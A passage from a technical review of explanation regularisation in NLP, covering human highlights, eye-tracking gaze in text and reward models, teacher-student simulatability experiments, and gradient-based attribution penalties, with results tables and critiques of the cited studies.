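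It then converts the human highlights on the 200 hotel reviews into attention weights. A new classifier starts from the encoder trained in the earlier steps and trains on these reviews with the usual joint objective. The explanation loss is the cosine distance (1 − cos) between the classifier's attention and the converted weights.

### Results on beer and hotel reviews

Bao and colleagues also tested the method on the beer reviews alone, using two aspects as sources and the third as the target. They left out the Wasserstein penalty, because all the texts are of the same kind, and added a term that keeps the converted attention close to the highlights. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 200 labelled target reviews in every case.

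| Method | Beer look | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel cleanliness | Hotel service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, labels only | 74.41 | 68.57 | 63.88 | 78.65 | 86.44 | 85.34 |
| The same with Zaidan and colleagues' constraint | 74.83 | 69.23 | 67.82 | 79.09 | 86.68 | 86.61 |
| Network that weights sentences by predicted rationales | 74.94 | 67.55 | 65.72 | 79.28 | 89.01 | 87.91 |
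| Transferred encoder, labels only | 72.75 | 69.92 | 74.66 | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Transferred encoder, copied highlights | 76.41 | 76.45 | 73.40 | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Transferred encoder, translated highlights | 79.53 | 77.94 | 75.24 | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
| Transferred encoder, oracle attention | 80.29 | 78.11 | 75.50 | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

Translating the human signal beat copying it on all six tasks, by an average of about two points for beer and three for hotels. On beer, translation came within half a point of oracle attention. On each hotel aspect, it also beat the best of the other methods, with about 15% fewer errors on average. The advantage held in learning curves averaged over five random seeds.

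Copying the highlights raised scores by 6.5 points on aroma but lowered them by 1.3 on palate and 1.0 on hotel service, compared with the same transferred encoder without highlights. Highlight length doesn't explain this pattern, because the highlights for aroma average 17.6 words and those for palate only 13.0. Zhong and colleagues had suspected that long highlights make poor targets.

The translated weights were also closer to oracle attention. The average cosine distance from oracle attention was 0.52 to 0.59 for human highlights, depending on the hotel aspect, and 0.24 to 0.31 after translation. For comparison, if the ideal weights for the twelve-word highlight above were 0.25 on each of the four important words, a classifier that copied the highlight perfectly would still be at a distance of 0.42 from them.

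Removing the Wasserstein penalty lowered accuracy on location from 84.52% to 82.36%, but lowered it by less than a percentage point on cleanliness and service. Removing the word-prediction task had a similar effect. With either one removed, translation still did better than copying on every hotel aspect.

A classifier trained without highlights needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three hotel aspects to match 200 highlighted ones. If highlighting doubles the cost of a label, the 200 highlighted reviews cost as much as 400 plain ones, which cuts the cost by a factor of between two and eight. This estimate leaves out the tens of thousands of labelled beer reviews. Beer reviewers rate each aspect themselves, so those labels needed no separate annotation, but many tasks have no related task with such labels. The networks were recurrent, and the gain might be smaller with a pretrained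 encoder.

### What an eye-tracker records

Readers' eyes move in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. An eye-tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) defines measures for each word, including the number of fixations, the duration of the first one, and the total reading time, which is the summed duration of all fixations on the word.

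Reading times are graded, so the yes-or-no objection doesn't apply to them, but the other objections do. In *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025) found that individual readers differed enough to justify running the experiments separately for each one. Gaze is also less specific than a highlight. A person would highlight different words in a hotel review for location and for cleanliness, but one ordinary reading produces a single set of times, whatever the label is about.

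People also dwell on long, rare or confusing words that have nothing to do with the label. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) applied a gaze-prediction model to a dataset of chatbot instructions and averaged its output by part of speech. Verbs scored 0.27, nouns 0.23, adjectives 0.14 and punctuation 0.13. Adjectives scored barely higher than punctuation, even though they often express the verdict in a review. The scores also favour long words, because a word's score is the sum of the scores of the pieces the tokenizer splits it into.

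Even difficulty explains only a little of the variation in fixation time from word to word. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, recorded the eye movements of 38 students reading short texts written by language models. The time students fixated on a word had a statistically significant correlation of only 0.072 with how unexpected the word was to a language model.

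### Gaze in text models

Barrett and colleagues used eye-tracking data for sentiment analysis in 2018, and Sood and colleagues built gaze into the attention of a network that paraphrases sentences in 2020. Later results with pretrained models are less encouraging. Kozlova and colleagues (2024) used gaze to guide such models in working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to. Kamp and colleagues report that this mostly brought no improvement over the ordinary models.

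Dini and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on recordings of 12 people who had each read a whole Agatha Christie novel. The model learnt to predict five gaze measures for each word, and they then trained it on ten language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they retrained the whole model on each task, the gaze training did little harm to its scores but brought no clear improvement. The model's attention moved closer to human reading patterns, even though the training never penalised attention directly.

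Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, report gains on judging whether sentences are grammatical. They extended direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, by adding a loss that penalises the gap between the model's sentence vectors and vectors derived from readers' gaze. Gaze data may suit this task better than most, since an ungrammatical sentence is likely to disrupt reading at the error.

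### Gaze in reward models

Most of the recent work concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

There is some evidence that gaze contains information about preferences. He and colleagues related their gaze recordings to preference labels that other people had given the same texts. In their statistical model, the probability that a text was preferred rose from 0.28 with the fewest backward jumps of the eyes to 0.79 with the most, and fell from 0.68 to 0.30 as fixation time increased. However, the study used only 39 texts, and it measured gaze over a whole text, so it does not show which words mattered.

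Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added predicted rather than recorded gaze to the reward model's input. A smaller model, trained on existing eye-tracking collections, predicts reading measures for each token. Another small network turns these measures into vectors, which the reward model receives either alongside the text or added to the text's vectors. The method has no attention penalty, and the reward model still needs the gaze predictions after training.

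They tested it on two collections of chatbot answers, each with about 6,000 training pairs, and counted how often the model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The gaze column gives the best of the three to six versions they tried.

| Collection | Base model | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
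| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

These gains are large, but they were measured on test sets of about 400 pairs each, and picking the best version somewhat overstates the method's benefit. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the best gaze models scored 58% to 61%, compared with 41% to 51% for the text-only models. The text-only models did no better than guessing there, so they are a weak baseline.

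Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, argue that these reward models should not use word-by-word gaze as it is. Readers of English take in letters on both sides of the point they look at, about 3 or 4 to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share that goes from token j to token i is proportional to

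exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

with one width σ for the left side and another for the right, both of which the reward model learns. The total reading time stays the same. With Llama 3 8B on OASST1, the learnt widths averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. At those values, a token two places to the right gets 85% of the weight that stays on the token itself, and one two places to the left gets 4%.

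The baseline used gaze without the spreading. When the model received gaze alongside the text, spreading raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1, from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 pairs. When gaze was added to the text's own vectors, the gains on OASST1 were only about two points.

As with highlights, a learnt conversion of the human signal worked better than the unconverted signal. But the conversion's human-like shape contributed very little. With a single learnt width for both sides, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2%, and the difference from using separate widths was well within the variation between runs. A fixed spread four times as wide on the right, similar to that of human readers, gave 71.5%. On HelpSteer2 the learnt spread was wider on the left, the opposite of the pattern in people reading English. Lee and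 colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to errors in the gaze predictions.

Galliamov and colleagues used gaze one stage later, when the chatbot trains on the rewards. Normally the reward is a single number for the whole answer, so it doesn't show which words earned it. They divided it among the tokens by passing the predicted reading times through a softmax, so tokens with longer reading times got larger shares. With one language model, training converged after 22 steps instead of 41, and with another after 31 instead of 53. The finished chatbots were about as good as those from ordinary training. A reward model with gaze in its input, like that of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, also saved steps (28 and 29).

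Some of the speed-up from dividing the reward may have little to do with gaze. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that training converges faster when the reward is divided according to the reward model's own attention, which requires no eye-tracking. Galliamov and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

### Is it the gaze that helps?

Predicted gaze is computed from the text alone, so it gives the reward model no information about how a person actually read that answer. It may still help by adding general knowledge about reading from the eye-tracking collections. But the extra vectors and the layers that produce them could also help on their own, and a comparison with a text-only model can't separate the two effects. A better control would keep the gaze input but take its values from other texts.

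One such control exists in work that applies gaze to models that answer questions about images. *ChartGaze* (2025), an example of this work, describes a close relative of attention supervision, a penalty on the squared difference between the model's attention over a chart and a map of where people looked. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports a control in which the gaze recordings in the training data were shuffled, so that each question came with someone's gaze on a different example. Agreement between the model and human gaze fell from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but accuracy only fell from 55.9% to 55.8%. This was a different kind of model and task, but it shows that training on gaze can make a model match where people look without improving its answers.

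The evidence for highlights is stronger, at least when labels are scarce. Bao and colleagues compared the same network with and without the highlights, and the translated highlights improved accuracy on all six tasks. Their 200 highlighted reviews were as useful as 800 to 3,100 labels, so the benefit should shrink once a task has several thousand labels of its own. Ordinary classifiers trained on all the available hotel labels reached 92% to 95% accuracy without highlights. The gaze experiments with reward models used thousands or tens of thousands of preference pairs, and none of these studies compares gaze with highlights on the same task. For a developer with a few hundred labelled texts and a related task with many labels, paying for highlights is the better-supported choice.

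## What does a student model learn from a teacher's attention?

Highlights and gaze come from people, but the reference signal can also come from another model, the teacher. Attribution methods disagree, and usually nobody knows which one is right, so Pruthi and colleagues used this kind of training to evaluate them. They judged a method by how well its explanations helped a second model, the student, learn to predict the teacher's outputs. Some of the students trained with an attention penalty, so the experiments also show what one network can learn from another's attention.

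### Predicting the teacher's outputs

The teacher labels a set of texts, and the student trains on those labels, including any that are wrong. The student's score, called simulation accuracy, is the share of new texts on which the student and teacher give the same label. An explanation's value is the simulation accuracy of a student trained with it minus that of a student trained without it.

Suppose the teacher is the classifier from the Marlow example, which relies on the actor's name. Its labels on the training reviews don't show whether it uses the name or the word "tedious", but an explanation that marks "Marlow" does. A student that learns from this explanation will label a review of Marlow's first good film negative. That label is wrong, but it counts as a success because it matches the teacher's.

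The student gets explanations only during training. If it also got them for the new texts, an explanation method could mark the first word of every review the teacher labels positive and the second word of every review it labels negative. The student could then match the teacher's label every time from the position of the marked word, without learning anything about how the teacher works. This code is useless when the new texts come without explanations, because the student would need the label to work out which word would have been marked.

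Explanations can leak the label when the student receives them on new texts, as it does in a test that Treviso and Martins proposed in 2020. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) report that models trained to do well on this test sometimes signalled the label by selecting only punctuation or function words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also supplies explanations at test time, so its scores may include some leakage.

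Withholding explanations still allows a method to use all of the teacher's parameters as its explanation. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only explanations that people can understand, such as marked words, and use several students, some with a different architecture from the teacher.

### Three ways to train on an explanation

The first is attention supervision:

student loss = label loss + λ × KL(explanation, student attention)

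The label loss uses the teacher's labels. The explanation is, as usual, weighted evenly over the marked tokens, with a tiny constant on the others. The paper's equation has a minus sign in front of λ, but its text describes the term as reducing the divergence. Because training minimises the loss, the term must be added. Subtracting it would push the student's attention away from the marked words.

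The second is multitask learning, which puts no penalty on attention. The student predicts the label and also predicts which tokens are marked:

student loss = −log p(label | text) − log p(marks | text)

Both predictions use the same encoder, so learning to find the marked words can change the vectors used to predict the label. This also works for networks without attention.

The third is for question answering and uses the links between question and passage that a list of marked words loses. For a question about who voices Mabel in *Gravity Falls*, the explanation links "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" and "gravity falls" to the same title in the passage. Pruthi and colleagues train on these pairs with an alignment loss:

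alignment loss = −λ log((a₁ + … + aₖ) / k)

Here k is the number of linked pairs, and each a is the average attention from a question phrase to its partner in the passage. With λ = 1 and attention of 0.05 and 0.15 on two pairs, the mean is 0.10 and the loss is 2.30. Raising the first value to 0.35 lowers the loss to 1.39. Because the loss depends only on the mean, high attention on one pair can make up for low attention on another.

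### People as teachers

Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students can benefit from explanations known to be useful. They used human rationales for film reviews from Movies and for the question-answering data with linked phrases. The "teacher's outputs" here are the correct labels and answers, so simulation accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The student was BERT-base. The table gives accuracy in percent for sentiment and F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for question answering.

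| Training | Sentiment, 600 examples | Sentiment, 900 | Sentiment, 1,200 | Questions, 500 | Questions, 1,500 | Questions, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Multitask | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 29.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Attention penalty | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Alignment loss | – | – | – | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

The attention penalty helped most when examples were few. With 600 highlighted reviews, the student did about as well as with 1,200 plain ones (81.5% against 81.1%). Zaidan and colleagues had found that highlighting roughly doubles the time per review, so the two sets would take about the same time to annotate. Highlighting is therefore useful mainly when more reviews are hard to get. In question answering with 500 examples, the alignment loss added 8.4 points and the plain attention penalty only 2.3,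 so much of the explanation's value was in the links.

They then damaged the film-review rationales by removing marks at random, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The student's accuracy tended to fall as this probability rose (correlation −0.72), as it should if accuracy is to measure explanation quality. But the test covers only missing marks, and marks on the wrong words might do more or less harm.

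### A model as the teacher

In the main experiments, the teacher is a model rather than a person. It is a BERT-base classifier trained on IMDb, a large set of film reviews, and it labels 93.5% of the test reviews correctly. Seven attribution methods are used to explain its predictions. Each marks the top 10% of tokens, so that every explanation holds the same amount of information. The two controls are random explanations, which mark 10% of the tokens at random, and trivial explanations, which mark the first 10% of tokens in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one, and so encode only the label.

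The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for four kinds of student. Layer conductance and DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compare the model's behaviour on the text with its behaviour on a reference input.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention penalty, 1,000 examples | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | Recurrent with attention, attention penalty, 1,000 | Recurrent without attention, multitask, 4,000 | Recurrent without attention, multitask, 8,000 |
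|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
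| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

For BERT-base with the attention penalty, the teacher's attention was the best explanation by a clear margin. Trivial explanations lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, probably because the penalty pulled the student's attention to the opening of the review even when the judgement was elsewhere. The best two methods ranked in the same order whether Pruthi and colleagues marked 5%, 20% or 40% of the tokens.

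They also gave the student the teacher's full attention weights instead of yes-or-no marks. This added 0.9 points with 500 examples and 0.1 with 2,000. Bao and colleagues had objected that yes-or-no marks are too coarse a target for attention, but in this case they worked almost as well as the full weights.

For question answering, the teacher was a model trained to give answers and phrase links together. Using its explanations in the alignment loss raised the student's F1 from 25.0 to 32.9 with 250 examples and from 52.6 to 55.5 with 4,000, but by only 0.6 points with 16,000.

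### Does the training method favour attention?

Pruthi and colleagues found that the teacher's attention does well with multitask learning, even in a recurrent student that has no attention. This is their reply to the suspicion that attention comes out best because the student trains through its own attention, which would make the teacher's attention the easiest signal to use.

The figures for that student support only part of this reply. With 8,000 examples attention was the best explanation, but with 4,000 it came third, behind layer conductance and integrated gradients. The results with 4,000 examples are also hard to interpret. Random marks raised accuracy by 4.7 points and attention raised it by 7.0, so any second task seems to have helped a student that was training badly. Even trivial explanations added 6.3 points, although Pruthi and colleagues write that these do not beat the control.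 The trivial explanations mark either the first or the second tenth of a review, depending on its label, so learning to predict the marks may have served as extra training on the labels.

The recurrent student with attention is more informative because it trained through its attention, yet the teacher's attention still ranked second to layer conductance. Among these students, the teacher's attention was clearly best only when the student was a BERT model, including when that student trained with multitask learning. The student's similarity to the teacher seems to be what matters. Another BERT model's attention may be easy for a BERT student to reproduce, whichever loss it trains with.

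Evidence from machine translation is similar. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) put scores from eight attribution methods directly into a student's attention. The teacher's attention was among the three that improved translations most. They also trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores. The scores it reproduced most accurately also helped students most, and attention was the easiest to reproduce. The students had the scores while translating, and the scores were computed from the finished translation, so some of the gain may be leakage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat the results only as a comparison between methods.

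A ranking from one kind of student may therefore not hold for another. Over all 21 pairs of student and training method in the sentiment experiments, the rank correlation averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied students. The problem is sharper when the students are language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models trained to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but made strong models' predictions worse.

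### Learning which heads to use

Averaging all the heads in the last layer is a convention, and nothing guarantees that those heads make the best explanation. Fernandes and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original test, train the explanation itself so that students learn more from it. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The student takes a training step on the joint loss, using the current explanations.
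2. The procedure measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's on held-out texts, without explanations.
3. It calculates how a small change in the explanations would have changed that error, by differentiating through the student's own training step.
4. It adjusts the explanations to lower the error, and leaves the teacher unchanged.

Training a new student to completion before each adjustment to the explanations would be ideal, but it would take far too much computation. Fernandes and colleagues instead train one student and the explanations together.

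The adjustable part is small, with one parameter per attention head. For each head they average the attention scores, before the softmax, over all the positions that attention starts from. This gives one score per token. The explanation is then

e = softmax(Σₕ wₕ sₕ)

where sₕ holds the scores from head h and wₕ is that head's weight. A function called sparsemax turns the parameters into weights that add up to 1. It picks the closest valid set of weights, which often includes exact zeros. Parameters of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while softmax would give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. Most heads end up with no weight, and the useful ones can be in any layer.

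The test on IMDb used a small encoder with 48 heads. The table gives median simulation accuracy in percent over five students.

| Teacher's explanation | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, learned heads | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

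Students trained on 500 examples with learned heads did as well as students trained on 2,000 with the last layer's attention. The comparison is slightly uneven because choosing the heads requires the teacher's outputs on held-out texts, and the other explanations don't use these, though 48 head weights can hold little information about individual texts. Integrated gradients did worse here than in the earlier experiments, possibly because Fernandes and colleagues kept the scores for every token instead of marking only the top ones.

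The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, the learned heads beat an equal average of all heads by 0.6 points with 2,250 examples and by almost nothing with 9,000. On a third task, predicting the quality score of a translation, the correlation between student and teacher with 4,200 examples was 0.77 without explanations, 0.82 with all heads equally and 0.86 with learned heads. With 8,400 examples, plain gradient norms did slightly better than the learned heads. Replacing sparsemax with softmax lowered the correlation at 4,200 examples to 0.74, below that of a student with no explanations.

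The heads were chosen without human input, so human rationales could serve as an independent check. On the Movies reviews, a word that people had marked scored higher than an unmarked one 73% of the time with the learned heads, and 68% of the time with all heads weighted equally. Picking the single best head using the human rationales gave 75%. Optimising an explanation to teach another network also made it more plausible, nearly as much as selecting a head for plausibility did.

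### Learning the teacher or learning the task

That result could also arise because a student can match an accurate teacher by getting good at the task. Words that people consider good evidence will help it do so whether or not the teacher used them. In the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, a student that always gave the correct label would agree with the teacher about 93.5% of the time. The BERT-base student trained on the teacher's attention with 1,000 examples reached 93.9%, so it could have achieved nearly all of that agreement by learning sentiment. If a classifier relies on Marlow's name, an explanation that marks "tedious" instead would raise the student's agreement with the classifier on most reviews and lower it only on the few where one word appears without the other.

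Simulation accuracy is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. LIME did best on both deletion tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.32 against 0.28 for attention, yet it barely helped the BERT-base student. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the deletion tests favour LIME because it works by altering texts in a similar way. Neither test settles which explanation is closer to what the teacher did. Another 2020 paper led by Pruthi showed that developers can train a model to place little attention on words it still relies on.

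The translation-quality results of Fernandes and colleagues are stronger evidence. The teacher's scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with human scores, but the students' correlation with the teacher rose to 0.86, so the students must have learned a good deal about that particular teacher.

A more direct remedy is to test on texts that the teacher gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues did this when they tried the protocol on people. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews each, with the teacher's predictions and explanations, then asked them to guess its output on 20 more reviews without explanations. The teacher was wrong on half of the reviews, so someone who judged the sentiment correctly every time would match its output 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 68% for the group that saw LIME explanations, 69% for attention and 75% for random marks, and none of the differences was statistically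 significant. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it found no sign that the explanation that worked best for BERT students helps people.

All three groups beat 50%, which may only mean that reviews that mislead a classifier also mislead people. Experiments with language models gave a similar result. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model takes the student's place. It sees a classifier's predictions and explanations for some examples, then predicts the classifier's output on others. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Given only the task description and the names of the classes, the language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and adding explanations helped little.

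Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" made the language models depend on what they had been shown, but it also allowed a fake explanation that merely named the predicted class to beat every real method, because it revealed what each label stood for. Withholding explanations at test time does not prevent this, since the student can learn what the labels mean during training and use that knowledge on every new text. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake explanation in every comparison that hides the class names.

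In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) trained students to reproduce a language model's answers to questions about a passage. Only the model's own step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. Sentences selected by an attribution method helped another language model predict the answers when it was shown those sentences, but the benefit did not carry over to students trained on them. Even the step-by-step reasoning mostly provided information about the task rather than about the model that wrote it. When another language model used this reasoning to predict a different model's answers, it got about three quarters of the benefit it got when predicting the answers of the model that wrote the reasoning.

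## How are attribution scores regularised without using attention?

The joint objective only requires attribution scores to be differentiable, so a developer can replace attention with another method and apply explanation regularisation to networks that have no attention. This also changes what the penalty acts on, because attention weights describe one operation inside a network, while the scores below mostly describe how the network's output depends on its input. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

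### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For each example, an annotator supplies a mask A, which is 1 for every feature that should not affect the prediction and 0 for the rest. The explanation loss for one example is

Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ ln pₖ)²

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. A mask of zeros switches the penalty off, so a developer can annotate only some of the examples.

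The mask is roughly the reverse of a human rationale. For the Marlow review, it would be 1 for "Marlow" and 0 for every other word. If xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, the classifier that relies only on the name has a penalty of 7.4, the one with −1.5 on each word has a penalty of 1.8, and the one that relies only on "tedious" has a penalty of 0. Zaidan and colleagues' constraint could not rule out the classifier with −1.5 on each word.

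Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on relevant features instead, but saw two problems. First, when a model is almost certain of a label, slightly changing one word hardly affects the probabilities, so the gradient should often be small even for a word the model relies on. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant word should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant word is 0.

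Their clearest result is on images of handwritten digits. They added a grey patch to each image, with a shade that gave away the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. A small network got only 55% of the test images right. With a mask over the patches, it did as well as the same network on ordinary digits, about 96%. (Gradient penalties have done worse on more realistic images.)

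On text, they tested only a variant without human masks. They trained a network to distinguish posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, masked the words with the largest gradients, trained another network, and repeated this. The networks relied on different words and mostly kept a high training accuracy, but their test accuracy was unstable. A person still has to decide which network uses the right words.

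The penalty strength λ is harder to choose than usual because validation texts tend to contain the same spurious features as the training texts. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ until the label loss and the penalty are about the same size, rather than picking the value with the best validation accuracy.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be 0 for a feature that matters. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall to 0 without the feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline b is an input that represents the absence of any features. The score of feature i is

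aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α is the position along the line.

Suppose integrated gradients are computed for f = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 3). The points on the line between them are (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5 over the line. Multiplying by 2, the change in x₁, gives a score of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The scores sum to 6, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at (2, 3) would give 6 for each, or 12 in total.

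If a developer sets a target of 0 for the first feature, the squared penalty is (3 − 0)² = 9. If the function also has a trainable weight w, so that f = w x₁x₂ with w = 1 at the start, the penalty becomes 9w², and gradient descent lowers it by reducing w. This also reduces the second feature's score, because both scores come from the same product. In a text classifier, a target of 0 for one word can similarly weaken what the network has learnt about that word in combination with its neighbours.

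Training on this penalty takes a lot of computation for two reasons. First, the score already contains a derivative of the output with respect to the input, and gradient descent has to differentiate it again with respect to the parameters. Here ∂f/∂x₁ is w x₂, which training must differentiate with respect to w. Large networks need such second derivatives for millions of parameters. Second, training has to approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at several points on the line, and each point requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough. In the example, their approximation gives each feature 3.3 with 10 points and 3.06 with 50.

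For text, they use vectors of zeros as the baseline. A vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, but it is a reasonable stand-in for a word that contributes nothing, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its vector.

### Identity terms in toxic comments

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, put integrated gradients into the training loss. Their starting point was a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first prediction to the word "gay". They added the penalty

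λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the score of word i for the toxic class and tᵢ is its target. The target was 0 for every word on a list of identity terms. For all other words they set the target equal to the current score, which removes those words from the penalty.

The model was a small convolutional network, which detects patterns in two, three or four adjacent words and keeps the strongest match for each. It had no attention mechanism, so the results are evidence about attribution penalties but not attention supervision. It was trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, just under 10% of which were toxic.

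They also tested the model on template sentences such as "I am ___" and "I hate ___", filling the blank with each identity term in turn. In the table, AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

| Training | F-score, all comments | F-score, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap, templates |
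|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Identity terms replaced by one special token | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 |
| Labels only, then two rounds with the penalty | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap without harming ordinary classification. "I am gay" and "I am straight" had toxicity probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on all comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, which is too little to count as an improvement over five runs. Replacing the identity terms with one token also eliminates the gap, because the templates become identical for every term, but it removes information the network needs to classify real comments.

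Training took 30 minutes with 50 points on the line and six minutes with 10, compared with one minute for ordinary training. Liu and Avci had already simplified the calculation by treating the word vectors as constants in the penalty, partly because second derivatives for them are slow to compute. The label loss still changed the vectors by adapting them to the rest of the network. The nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words before the penalty was added, and mostly unrelated, neutral words with it.

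They also used the penalty to raise scores, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words, and trained on small samples of the data. With 5% of the comments, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. The penalty clearly improved accuracy with 1% and 5% of the data but made less difference with 10%, because ordinary training had started to pick up the toxic words without it. At the smallest sample sizes, however, a rule that flags every comment containing a listed word did better than either network. A developer with such a list and about a thousand labelled comments might therefore be better off using the list directly.

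Liu and Avci note that their method makes the network ignore identity terms even when someone uses the term itself as an insult. Someone also has to write the list of terms, so the method has the same weaknesses as a blacklist.

### Rewarding the marked words

In text, it is often unrealistic to call any word completely irrelevant, even a word like "the". Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, make this objection to Ross and colleagues' masks and argue that people find it easier to identify words that support a label. Their explanation loss is

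Σᵢ max(0, −Zᵢ gᵢ)

where Zᵢ is 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest, and gᵢ is the sum of the gradients over all the numbers in a word's vector. A marked word adds to the loss only if its sum is negative. Since the loss depends on the sign and sets no target size, it avoids having to decide how large a relevant word's gradient should be.

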